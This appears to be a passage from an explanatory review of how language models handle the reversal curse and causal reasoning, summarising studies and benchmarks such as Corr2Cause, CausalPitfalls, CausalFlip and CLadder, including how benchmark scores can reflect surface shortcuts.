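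Other relations may be harder to read in the right direction, even in context. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five small open models a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage and asked for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr". The options were "child", "father" and an unrelated relation. Scores on thousands of such questions were mostly poor, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored under 1% in one condition, far worse than guessing. But the question is ambiguous. The expected answer is "child", because Aage is Niels's child, though "father" is just as reasonable, because Aage's father is Niels. A model that consistently chose the second reading would score close to zero without misunderstanding the sentence.

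Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents. It named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise as her son. Since the second test used only pairs from the first, each failure involved a fact that GPT-4 could recall in the other direction.

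The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the experiment on invented people, because outsiders do not know which sentences were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. That training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why next-token training stores one direction

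When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, it reads her name and then has to predict the description. Training therefore raises P(description | name). The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" depends on P(name | description) instead. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) P(name) / P(description)

Someone with a list of directors and their works could read it backwards to find who directed a given work. Next-token training, however, only corrects predictions the model makes, and the model predicts the name before it reaches the description. If every training sentence puts A before B, the model gets plenty of practice at predicting B from A but none at predicting A from B.

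*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves this for very simple models. In these models, the weight that leads from A to B is separate from the weight that leads from B to A, and training on one order does not strengthen the other. Experiments in the paper show the same asymmetry in larger networks. Berglund and colleagues cite similar evidence from ordinary pre-training. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's answers, and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the reverse order.

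### A proof that "A is A" can help

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a one-layer model can recall a fact in the reverse of the order it was learned in, without being shown both orders, if its training data also includes statements that each thing is itself.

Their model receives a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and has to produce another name. It stores what it learns in a table W, in which the entry W(y, x) is the amount by which reading x raises the score of the answer y. For a name s and a relation r, the score of y is

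score(y) = ½ W(y, s) + ½ W(y, r)

Suppose the model learns from "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar sentences about other couples. It can answer "Who is Bob's wife?" only if W(Alice, Bob) is larger than W(Carol, Bob) and the entries for all the other wives. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a high W(Bob, Alice). It puts no direct requirement on W(Alice, Bob), because Bob appears only as an answer.
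2. Many different tables would answer all the training questions correctly. By an earlier theorem, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This is a measure of a table's size that favours tables whose rows follow a few common patterns.
3. If the data contains only marriages, the smallest table has the same entry for every woman in Bob's column. The model can't tell which one is his wife.
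4. Adding "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob" requires W(Alice, Alice) and W(Bob, Bob) to be high as well. In the smallest table that meets all these requirements, W(Alice, Bob) is higher than the entries for the other women, so the model answers "Alice".

A simplified case with one couple shows why the fourth step works. Suppose training sets three entries of the table to the values below, and let x stand for W(Alice, Bob), which no training sentence sets.

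| | Marriage only: input Alice | Marriage only: input Bob | With "A is A": input Alice | With "A is A": input Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Alice | 0 | x | 1 | x |
| Output Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of the first table is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. The norm of the second table is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1. Filling in the missing link with x = 1 makes both rows identical, so a single pattern describes the whole table.

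The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". A real model would have to learn this from other text. The proof also covers only one layer, with the attention to the name and the relation fixed in advance.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 100 made-up couples. Trained on the marriages alone, the model answered none of the reversed questions. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice", the closest match to the theory, did not help. The model answered about 50% of the reversed questions when the training data combined a longer version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each marriage. A test on parents and children gave a similar result.

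The longer sentence contains more of the answer than "Alice is Alice" does. Anyone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can replace "Alice's husband" with "Bob" in it and get "The wife of Bob is Alice". Training on it also taught the model to wrongly repeat the name in the question ("The wife of Bob is Bob"). Results depended heavily on how many tokens a name had, ranging from nearly 100% for one-token numbers used as names to only about 10% for three-token names. The method is mainly of theoretical interest for now, since a developer who can write a special sentence about every couple could write "Bob's wife is Alice" instead.

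### Training on gaps and on reversed text

Some language models learn by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next token. If the gap is at the start of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model has to predict her name from the description, which next-token training on that sentence doesn't require.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how much it helps to train a model to predict earlier words from later ones. They used two methods. The first was ordinary gap-filling, as in the older model BERT. The second kept next-token prediction but put a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence. Most training facts appeared in both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Models trained only on next-token prediction scored close to 0%.

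| Test facts | Gap-filling | Next-token prediction after a copy with gaps | Either method, if the first-named item is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model could recall a fact in reverse order only if it sometimes had to predict the first-named item during training. Seeing the whole sentence at once was not enough, nor was practice at filling in the other words.

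Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the activations to find out whether a model that can answer in both directions stores one fact or two. If it stored one, the activations for a fact and its reverse should be close together, but they were far apart. The researchers also trained a linear probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. For the next-token model, the probe could not distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. These results suggest that the model stores the two orders separately, but they are not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss more complicated connections.

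Research on model editing is consistent with this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that editing a stored fact in one direction can leave the model's answer to the reverse question unchanged.

Masked diffusion models are also trained to fill gaps in text, and they write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several rounds. Many researchers expected them to avoid the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models, LLaDA-8B, on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and asked it about them in four ways.

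| Question | Direction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | As in training | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | As in training, but reworded | 24.45% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reversed | 24.92% |
| Who is B's child? | Reversed | 46.73% |

He et al. conclude that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. Their table supports this only in part, because rewording the question without reversing it hurt performance as much as reversing it did. LLaDA still did far better than GPT-3 had on its reversed questions.

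Filling gaps does not obviously explain even this partial success. A gap at the start of "A is B" trains the model to predict A when B is on its right, but in the reversed question B is on the left. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) show that a one-layer model stores the link from B to A only once, wherever the two words appear, and that position affects only how much attention the model gives B. Strengthening the link in one arrangement therefore helps in the other. This is compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, since predicting A from B and predicting B from A would still use different links.

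A simpler remedy is to train an ordinary model on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept names intact in the reversed copies, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" did not become "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Accuracy in the untrained direction rose from 0% to 100% on artificial facts. On real questions that gave a parent and asked for the celebrity, it rose only from 0.9% to 3.6% with the best version of the method. The model was small, with 1.4 billion weights, and answered few of these questions correctly in either direction.

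One of their tests resembles diagnosis from symptoms. The models read made-up biographies that began with the person's name and then had to identify people from details of their lives. With reverse training, a model could name 99.0% of people from six details but none from the date of birth alone.

*LEDOM* (2025) trained a model only on reversed text. Given the words "is the author of Harry Potter", such a model can produce the name that comes before them.

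### The gap in models from 2025

In the most recent large test, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a question as direct if its answer was the item the Wikipedia text mentions second, and as reverse if its answer was the item mentioned first.

The researchers first checked whether each model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the missing item and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this check for 95% to 98% of the facts. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

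A gap of 9 points is far smaller than the gap of more than 96 points for GPT-3's description-first facts, but the two experiments differ in more than the age of the models. A fact in Wikipedia may also appear on many other websites, in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues made sure that their models were trained on only one order. GPT-5 may have a smaller gap because it was trained on more text, even if it learns from each sentence in the same one-sided way.

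When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell to 2 points. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024), found that worked examples of step-by-step reasoning hardly helped models that had learned a fact in one order. Those models were older and had no other text about the fact to draw on. A model that has more information about a subject can generate several possible answers and check each one in the order it learned.

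The same explanation may apply to multiple-choice questions, where Calderon and colleagues found reverse questions no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it. An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suggests another reading. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts about invented celebrities, then gave it a description and tested whether it could name the person. When the name had come first in training, the model produced the right name only 2.7% of the time but picked it from four options 78.3% of the time. When the description had come first, the model produced the name far more often but picked it from the options only 31.4% of the time, not much better than guessing.

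When Lin and colleagues asked similar models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from one of the names. If the name came before the description in training, the model can go through the options and recall a description for each, but this fails if the description came first. The options help by turning a reverse question into several forward ones, so a correct choice does not prove that the model has stored the fact in the reverse direction.

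### Failing to name a cause is different from reversing an arrow

None of the facts so far have been causal. When "is" joins the two sides of a true sentence, swapping them gives another true sentence. If Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Tereshkova. Other relations need different wording after the swap. "A is the parent of B" becomes "B is the child of A", and "A causes B" becomes "B is caused by A".

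"A causes B" implies that B is caused by A, but not that B causes A. The reversal curse is the failure to produce A when asked what causes B, whereas a reversed arrow is the mistake of treating B as the cause of A. In the family example, GPT-4 failed to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son; the equivalent of a reversed arrow would have been to call her his daughter.

The reversal curse is easy to confuse with an error about causal direction. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) describes the curse as the failure of models trained on causal statements to infer the "diagnostic inverse". Diagnosis does go from effect to cause, but the original experiments were about celebrities, their parents, and instructions to give certain answers to certain questions.

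For example, the blood pressure drug lisinopril can cause a dry cough. A model might learn this from a text that names the drug first and then lists its side effects. A patient who asks what is causing their cough needs the model to get from the cough to the drug.

- With the reversal curse, the model may suggest a cold, smoke or an allergy and leave out the drug. Its advice is incomplete, and the patient may treat the wrong cause.
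- With a reversed arrow, the model would take the cough to be the reason why people need lisinopril. It might then recommend treating the cough so that the patient can stop taking the drug.

The reversal curse is also easier to work around. The patient can list their medicines or ask "Could lisinopril be causing my cough?", so the model can start from the drug. Looking up the cough in a medical reference also helps, because it puts the relevant sentence in the model's context. Neither reliably corrects a false belief that the cough comes first, although a clear enough reference might.

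Some software already does this kind of check. *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* describes a system in which one language model suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes and another lists the typical symptoms of each suggested disease. A third compares their outputs, and the system reconsiders any diagnosis that scores low. The second step goes from cause to effect, the order in which medical textbooks usually present a disease. It can remove wrong suggestions, but the system may still miss a disease that the first model never suggests.

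No published experiment appears to have taught a model causal facts in one order and then asked for the cause, so it is unknown how often the reversal curse affects causal advice. The curse probably doesn't affect common facts, since text tends to state them in both orders. It is more likely to affect rare side effects and unusual faults.

In the closest experiment, by Joshi and colleagues, the models took the first-mentioned event for the cause. That preference could be a retrieval failure that looks like confusion about causal direction, since a model that can predict Y after X, but not X after Y, will favour any sentence that names X first.

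Models show a related imbalance on causal questions that include all the information they need. In the COPA test, a model reads about a situation and chooses the more plausible of two causes or two effects. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT and Llama 2 7B were better at choosing effects than causes. The paper suggests this is because an event may have many more possible causes than effects. That would make causes harder to name even for a model that had stored every fact in both directions.

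Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on invented illnesses, each with exactly one cause. Half of the training sentences would name the cause first and half the illness first. If the models struggled to name causes only when the cause had come first in training, the reversal curse would be responsible. Asking the same models whether the illness produces the cause would show whether they had also mistaken the causal direction.

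## Working out direction from correlations

The models in the last two sections answered from their training text. Someone with an unreliable server may have only measurements that nobody has written about, so the causal direction has to come from those measurements. Two correlated variables are not enough to determine it, as the town example showed, but a third variable sometimes makes it possible.

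### What a third variable can reveal

Suppose an engineer notes every hour whether a server's memory is full, whether its queue of requests is long, and whether its pages load slowly. Each problem is present half the time. Memory matches the queue in 90% of hours (full when the queue is long, free when it is short), and page speed matches the queue equally often. At least three stories fit:

- Full memory lengthens the queue, and the long queue slows the pages.
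- Slow pages make users reload, which lengthens the queue, and the long queue fills the memory.
- A long queue fills the memory and also slows the pages.

In all three stories, the three problems occur together in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5% of hours, and every other combination also has the same frequency in each story. Memory and page speed are correlated overall but independent once the queue is held fixed. For example, when the queue is long, pages are slow 90% of the time whether or not the memory is full.

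The pattern of correlations is different in a fourth story, where full memory and slow pages occur independently and each lengthens the queue. This makes the queue a collider. Memory and page speed are independent across all hours but correlated among hours with a long queue.

| Causal graph | Memory and page speed, all hours | Same, with the queue held fixed | Slow pages after adding plenty of memory |
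|---|---|---|---|
| memory → queue → pages | Correlated | Independent | 18% |
| memory ← queue ← pages | Correlated | Independent | 50% |
| memory ← queue → pages | Correlated | Independent | 50% |
| memory → queue ← pages | Independent | Correlated | 50% |

Causal graphs that imply the same independences, like the first three in the table, are called Markov equivalent. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose causes are not linked to each other. More hours of records would not help the engineer choose among the first three graphs, although only the first makes buying memory worthwhile. Some statistical methods can distinguish between equivalent graphs, but they need extra assumptions about the equations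 that generate the data.

### How an algorithm orients the arrows

The Peter–Clark (PC) algorithm, named after the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses colliders to find as many arrows as the independences allow. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five variables, A to E. A and B are independent. B and D are independent once A and C are held fixed, and so are D and E. C and E are independent once A and B are held fixed. Every other pair stays correlated whatever is held fixed. The problem is to determine whether A and C have a common effect.

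1. Start with a link between every pair and remove the link from any pair that is independent under some condition. Six links remain: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. Look for colliders. A and B are not linked to each other, but both are linked to C. If C were a step between them or a common cause, they would correlate, and they don't. The arrows must therefore be A → C ← B. The same argument gives A → E ← B.
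3. Work out what else follows. An arrow from D to C would make C a collider between B and D, but B and D are independent when C is held fixed together with A, which rules that out. The arrow must be C → D.
4. Avoid loops. Since A causes C and C causes D, an arrow from D to A would close a circle, so the last arrow is A → D.

D is therefore a common effect of A and C. Here the algorithm determines all six directions. In the server example, it would determine none and would show only the links between memory and the queue and between the queue and page speed.

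The method assumes that no independence arises by coincidence, for example because two effects cancel exactly. Its basic form also assumes there are no hidden common causes. Without that second assumption, step 2 shows only that C does not cause A or B, because a hidden common cause could produce the correlation between A and C.

### Corr2Cause and its early scores

Jin and colleagues turned this kind of puzzle into a test called Corr2Cause. They generated the 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables, grouped them into 2,376 classes of equivalent graphs, and described each class's correlations and independences in plain English. The variables are named with letters, so a model cannot rely on training data about them.

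Each item adds a claim that one variable directly or indirectly causes another, or that two variables have a common cause or a common effect. The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph of the class. For the server, the answer would be "no" for the claim that memory directly affects the queue, because it holds in only one of the three equivalent graphs.

The test set has 1,162 items, and always answering "no" would be right on about 85% of them. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, as in the tests on causal graphs, but with valid claims instead of true arrows. Answering by coin toss scores 20.4 out of 100. GPT-3.5 scored 21.7 and GPT-4 scored 29.1, and 79% of the claims GPT-4 accepted were invalid. The highest score among the 17 models was 33.4, by BART MNLI, a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

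Fine-tuning on about 206,000 similar items seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then made two separate changes to the test that didn't affect its logic. They reworded the claims, and they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

| Fine-tuned model | Original test (F1) | Claims reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
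| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

These models had evidently learned patterns of letters and phrases along with whatever they learned about causes. Renaming the variables hurt RoBERTa most on claims about indirect causes. It still rarely accepted a false claim of this kind, but it now found only 18% to 30% of the valid ones, so most of these errors were missed conclusions rather than reversals of causal direction.

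Corr2Cause reports separate scores for claims about direction and claims about common causes, but these scores do not show which kind of error a model made. A model might wrongly accept "A directly causes B" because it reversed the causal direction, overlooked a common cause, or assumed a direction that the correlations leave undetermined, and its yes-or-no answer would be the same in each case. The test also cannot show whether a model would consider a hidden confounder, because every item states that the listed variables form a closed system.

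### Scores of models that reason in writing

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, do far better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, described the PC algorithm in a prompt and asked for an answer, then split the work into four prompts, one for each stage. Sun and colleagues also explained the algorithm. In their staged version, the model writes the causal graph in a fixed format and then checks the claim against it.

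| Model | Tested by | One answer (F1) | In stages (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| o3-mini | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 66.28 | 83.83 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sun and colleagues | 77.48 | 86.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Sun and colleagues | 85.39 | 88.58 |

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also scored each stage. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini removed exactly the right links and found nearly all the colliders. They lost points working out the remaining arrows and more points checking whether the claim held in every possible graph.

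On the five-variable puzzle above, which comes from Corr2Cause, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly removed the link between A and D, and concluded that A and C had no common effect. When it had to write down the graph first, it correctly identified D as a common effect. To test whether the model was using such graphs, Sun and colleagues hid the correlations and substituted a graph that made the opposite answer correct. The model switched its answer in 173 of 192 cases.

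Renaming variables and rewording claims no longer sharply reduce scores. In one run with a single answer per item, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original test, 72.3 with renamed variables and 75.4 with reworded claims. A version of GPT-5.6 that wrote down the graph first was right on about 91% of items if the 64 on which the procedure failed are counted as errors, and about 96% if they are excluded. Since the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these, Corr2Cause is probably close to solved for models that have been told the method.

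When Sun and colleagues replaced their explanation of the algorithm with a simple request for a causal analysis, Qwen's score fell from 86.4 to 36.2, even though it still had to write a graph. A user who pastes correlations into a chatbot is unlikely to include such an explanation, although stronger models may need less help.

Larger problems are also harder. On random graphs with seven variables, Qwen accepted only 18% of valid claims when it answered in one go, compared with 87% when it wrote down the graph first. With eight variables, writing down the graph raised Qwen's F1 score from 9 to 60. These results come from single runs on small sets of items.

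The graphs show direction errors more clearly than the answers do. In about 3% of items, the only fault in Qwen's graph was an unjustified arrow, such as A → B → C when the data left the directions open. Of the 32 wrong answers that Sun and colleagues sorted by hand, 13 came from missing or extra links and 6 from mishandling open directions. They chose these cases to show the range of errors, so the proportions are only suggestive. Still, when the correlations are stated clearly, models that get direction wrong seem more likely to assert a direction the data leave open than to reverse an arrow.

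### CausalPitfalls and the step from data to conclusion

In Corr2Cause, the model receives a complete list of statistical independences, whereas an engineer with a spreadsheet has to work them out from noisy numbers and decide which calculations to run. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) points out that most tests cover either causal reasoning without realistic data analysis or data analysis without a known causal structure.

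The CausalPitfalls test covers some of both. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, simulated 75 datasets from structural causal models, so they knew the true effects. Each dataset has more than 500 rows. The questions cover six kinds of pitfall:

- confounders and biased selection of cases, including Simpson's paradox
- mistaking observational data for an experiment, and misjudging the size of an effect
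- counterfactuals
- effects that pass through intermediate steps
- finding the direction of an effect and the structure of a causal graph
- applying a result to other groups, places or times.

Models either answered directly from the data or wrote code and answered after receiving its output. GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of required points. Three statistics students also marked 150 of the answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

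The table gives the scores, as percentages of the maximum, for the two models that did best with code.

| Task | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | 25.7 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| Which of two variables is the cause | 18.4 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 22.6 |
| Which graphs the data leave possible | 14.3 | 20.7 | 33.1 | 31.6 |
| Average of the six kinds | 25.2 | 37.3 | 40.7 | 43.0 |

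Code helped greatly with Simpson's paradox, where the model has to compare rates within subgroups. It helped much less with direction, where o4-mini did worse with code than without it. To see how the direction task works, suppose that sleep and mood are correlated, that street noise directly affects only sleep, and that sunshine directly affects only mood. If sleep affects mood, noise will predict mood, but sunshine will not predict sleep. If mood affects sleep, sunshine will predict sleep, but noise will not predict mood. Code can help only after the model has identified these two comparisons as the way to determine the direction.

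Under the marking scheme, a model that names the right cause still loses points if it leaves out the two required regressions and their p-values, so the direction scores don't show how often the models got the direction right. Du and colleagues also limited every model to 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a statistical analysis and may have hurt o4-mini in particular, since it reasons before answering. The newest models tested date from April 2025.

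o4-mini did worse when questions gave fewer hints. The easiest questions name the confounder to adjust for, while the hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome. When answering directly, o4-mini scored 60.7% on the easiest questions and 17.8% on the hardest. With code, it scored 56.7% and 32.8%. People who ask for advice seldom know which confounder to mention, so their questions are more like the hardest ones.

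CausalPitfalls, by Du and colleagues, tests causal direction and confounders in separate tasks, so its results can show whether a model is weaker at one than the other. The paper does not report how often a model chose the reverse direction and how often it gave no clear answer.

### CausalFlip and matching on wording

The fine-tuned models in Corr2Cause relied on wording that happened to go with the right answer. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, designed a test in which such reliance leads to the wrong answer. They wrote pairs of similar questions about the same three events, with opposite answers. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

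- Will more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
- Will the monsoon season cause more umbrella sales and more traffic jams? (Yes.)

A model was trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would be wrong every time. In half of the pairs, the answer is "yes" to the first form of question and "no" to the second, so a model can't work out the answer from the form alone. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during "city budget week", but the budget week causes neither the practice nor the speed.

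Wang and colleagues built three sets of 1,000 test questions, based on common causes, chains and common effects. They used only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows its accuracy after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Common causes | Chains | Common effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
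| Reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first two rows to matching on wording. This explains the scores only in part, because a model that relied entirely on wording would score close to 0% after training on the answers. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing from the answers, right or wrong.

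A second experiment gives better evidence about wording. Wang and colleagues placed the same passage, unrelated to the causes, before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on full reasoning, and by 9 points for the model trained on reasoning that they gradually removed. A model that relied only on causal structure would not have lost accuracy.

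The large gains from training on reasoning are harder to interpret. The reasoning for the umbrella question is that umbrella sales have no causal path to traffic jams and adjusting for the monsoon season removes the connection. This nearly reveals the answer to the other question in the pair, which is in the test. So the model may have remembered the causal structure of those events without getting better at working out a new one.

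CausalFlip is good for detecting missed confounders, since a model that answers "yes" to the umbrella question has missed one. It cannot detect reversed causal direction, because it has no question about whether traffic jams increase umbrella sales. It also provides no correlations, so the model has to rely on prior knowledge of the events, as in the tests on pairs of names.

### When the data cannot settle the question

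A model that names the wrong cause may not have had enough information to identify the right one. If a test gave a model only the server records and marked it down for not choosing the first graph, we couldn't judge its reasoning from a low score.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) write in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that a chain and a common cause produce identical descriptions in Corr2Cause but need opposite answers, which would make some items impossible. This objection fails because the two graphs are Markov equivalent, and Corr2Cause gives each claim one answer for the whole equivalence class. The answer "no" means that the claim does not follow from the description, which a careful reasoner can always work out.

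Roy and Parbhoo's main argument concerns graphs that are nearly equivalent. They prove that, for a certain class of predictors, the scores of two competing answers differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where δ measures how different the two cases look to the predictor, κ limits the size of its features and B the size of its weights. As graphs grow, their descriptions become more alike and δ shrinks, so the right answer's maximum advantage shrinks too. The theorem applies to language models only if fine-tuning and prompting make them behave like these predictors. Qwen scored 92 on seven-variable graphs after writing down each graph, which suggests that this limit does not yet restrict performance at that size.

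Roy and Parbhoo propose asking a language model whether one variable would change if someone set another, then having a separate program combine the answers. This can organise the reasoning, but it adds no data. If the correlations don't determine a direction, the model can only guess what an intervention would do. Roy and Parbhoo report large gains on graphs of up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in that test is "no", so a program that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

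CausalPitfalls addresses the objection more directly. Its direction task includes the extra variables needed to determine the causal direction. In a second task, the direction remains open, and a model gets full marks only if it lists all three equivalent graphs. Models did poorly on the second task too, which the objection cannot explain.

Newer models are fairly good at noticing that information is missing, at least in stories. In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) built questions from news events and removed a key cause from some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 correctly judged whether a question could be answered 82% and 85% of the time, respectively. They were much worse at judging whether a proposed chain of causes was correct, scoring 59% and 56%, not far above chance. Grok 4 scored 77% on that task. A faulty chain could contain any kind of mistake, so these scores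 also do not distinguish reversed arrows from missed confounders.

A good answer to the engineer would be that nobody can tell from these records whether more memory will help, but that the engineer could find out by adding memory to one server for a week.

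## Predicting the effect of a change from a written description

Someone who knows the causal graph can often calculate what a change will do. If the engineer knew that full memory lengthens the queue and that a long queue slows the pages, they could use the percentages in the records to calculate how much adding memory would help. CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning, measures whether language models can do such calculations from a short text that gives the graph and the numbers.

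### How CLadder builds a question

CLadder is a program that generates questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues, who also developed Corr2Cause, released it in 2023 and named it after the ladder of causation, Pearl's term for his three levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question combines a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query about that graph, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that puts everything into English. The answer is always "yes" or "no".

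A question about an intervention might read like this (the example is invented):

> Irrigation has a direct effect on soil moisture and on the harvest. Soil moisture has a direct effect on the harvest. Without irrigation, the probability of a good harvest is 42%. With irrigation, it is 61%. Will irrigation decrease the chance of a good harvest?

The correct solution has four steps:

1. Draw the graph: irrigation → moisture → harvest, and irrigation → harvest.
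2. Put the question into symbols: is P(good harvest | do(irrigation)) lower than P(good harvest | do(no irrigation))?
3. Look for back-door paths. No arrow points to irrigation, so there are none, and the probabilities under intervention equal the observed ones, 61% and 42%.
4. Compare them. Irrigation raises the chance of a good harvest by 19 percentage points, so the answer is "no".

Only the third step depends on causes. A model that skips straight to the fourth step still gets this question right because the graph has no confounder. If wealth were a confounder, with richer farmers both irrigating more and buying better seed, the solution would need the adjustment formula.

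### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 answered about 62% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and older models did little better than guessing. Jin and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to about 70% with a prompt called CausalCoT, which instructs the model to extract the graph, identify the type of question, write it in symbols, collect the numbers, derive a formula and calculate the result.

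CausalCoT did not always help. In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested it on CLadder's counterfactual questions with two Gemini 1.5 models, and accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.8%.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the CLadder program to write 9,866 new questions and gave them to older and newer models.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
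|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Taken at face value, current models' scores on CLadder mean they can predict the effects of interventions from a description more than nine times out of ten. Clarke and colleagues audited CLadder in a paper published in October 2026, and they think the scores have a different explanation.

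### Patterns that give away the answer

Clarke and colleagues read the program's code and found several ways to get the right answer without any causal reasoning:

- In many questions about the effect of a treatment, it is enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Some of these questions contain seven probabilities, but the first two nearly always settle the answer.
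- Questions about collider bias have the same answer whatever the graph and the numbers. If the question is whether X affects Y, the answer is "no", and if it is whether X does not affect Y, the answer is "yes".
- In the easy version of CLadder, the effects in a story usually have fixed signs, so recognising the story is often enough. The hard version systematically reverses the signs.

To test how many questions such patterns could answer, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. Each tree makes simple checks, such as whether the first number is larger than the second. The forest received only surface features of each question, including its length, three of its probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". Even without the causal graph, it answered 87% of new questions correctly.

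Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, that had probably not seen CLadder before. The models scored 52% to 64% before fine-tuning, and all of them passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The smallest model improved about as fast as the largest, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning shortcuts.

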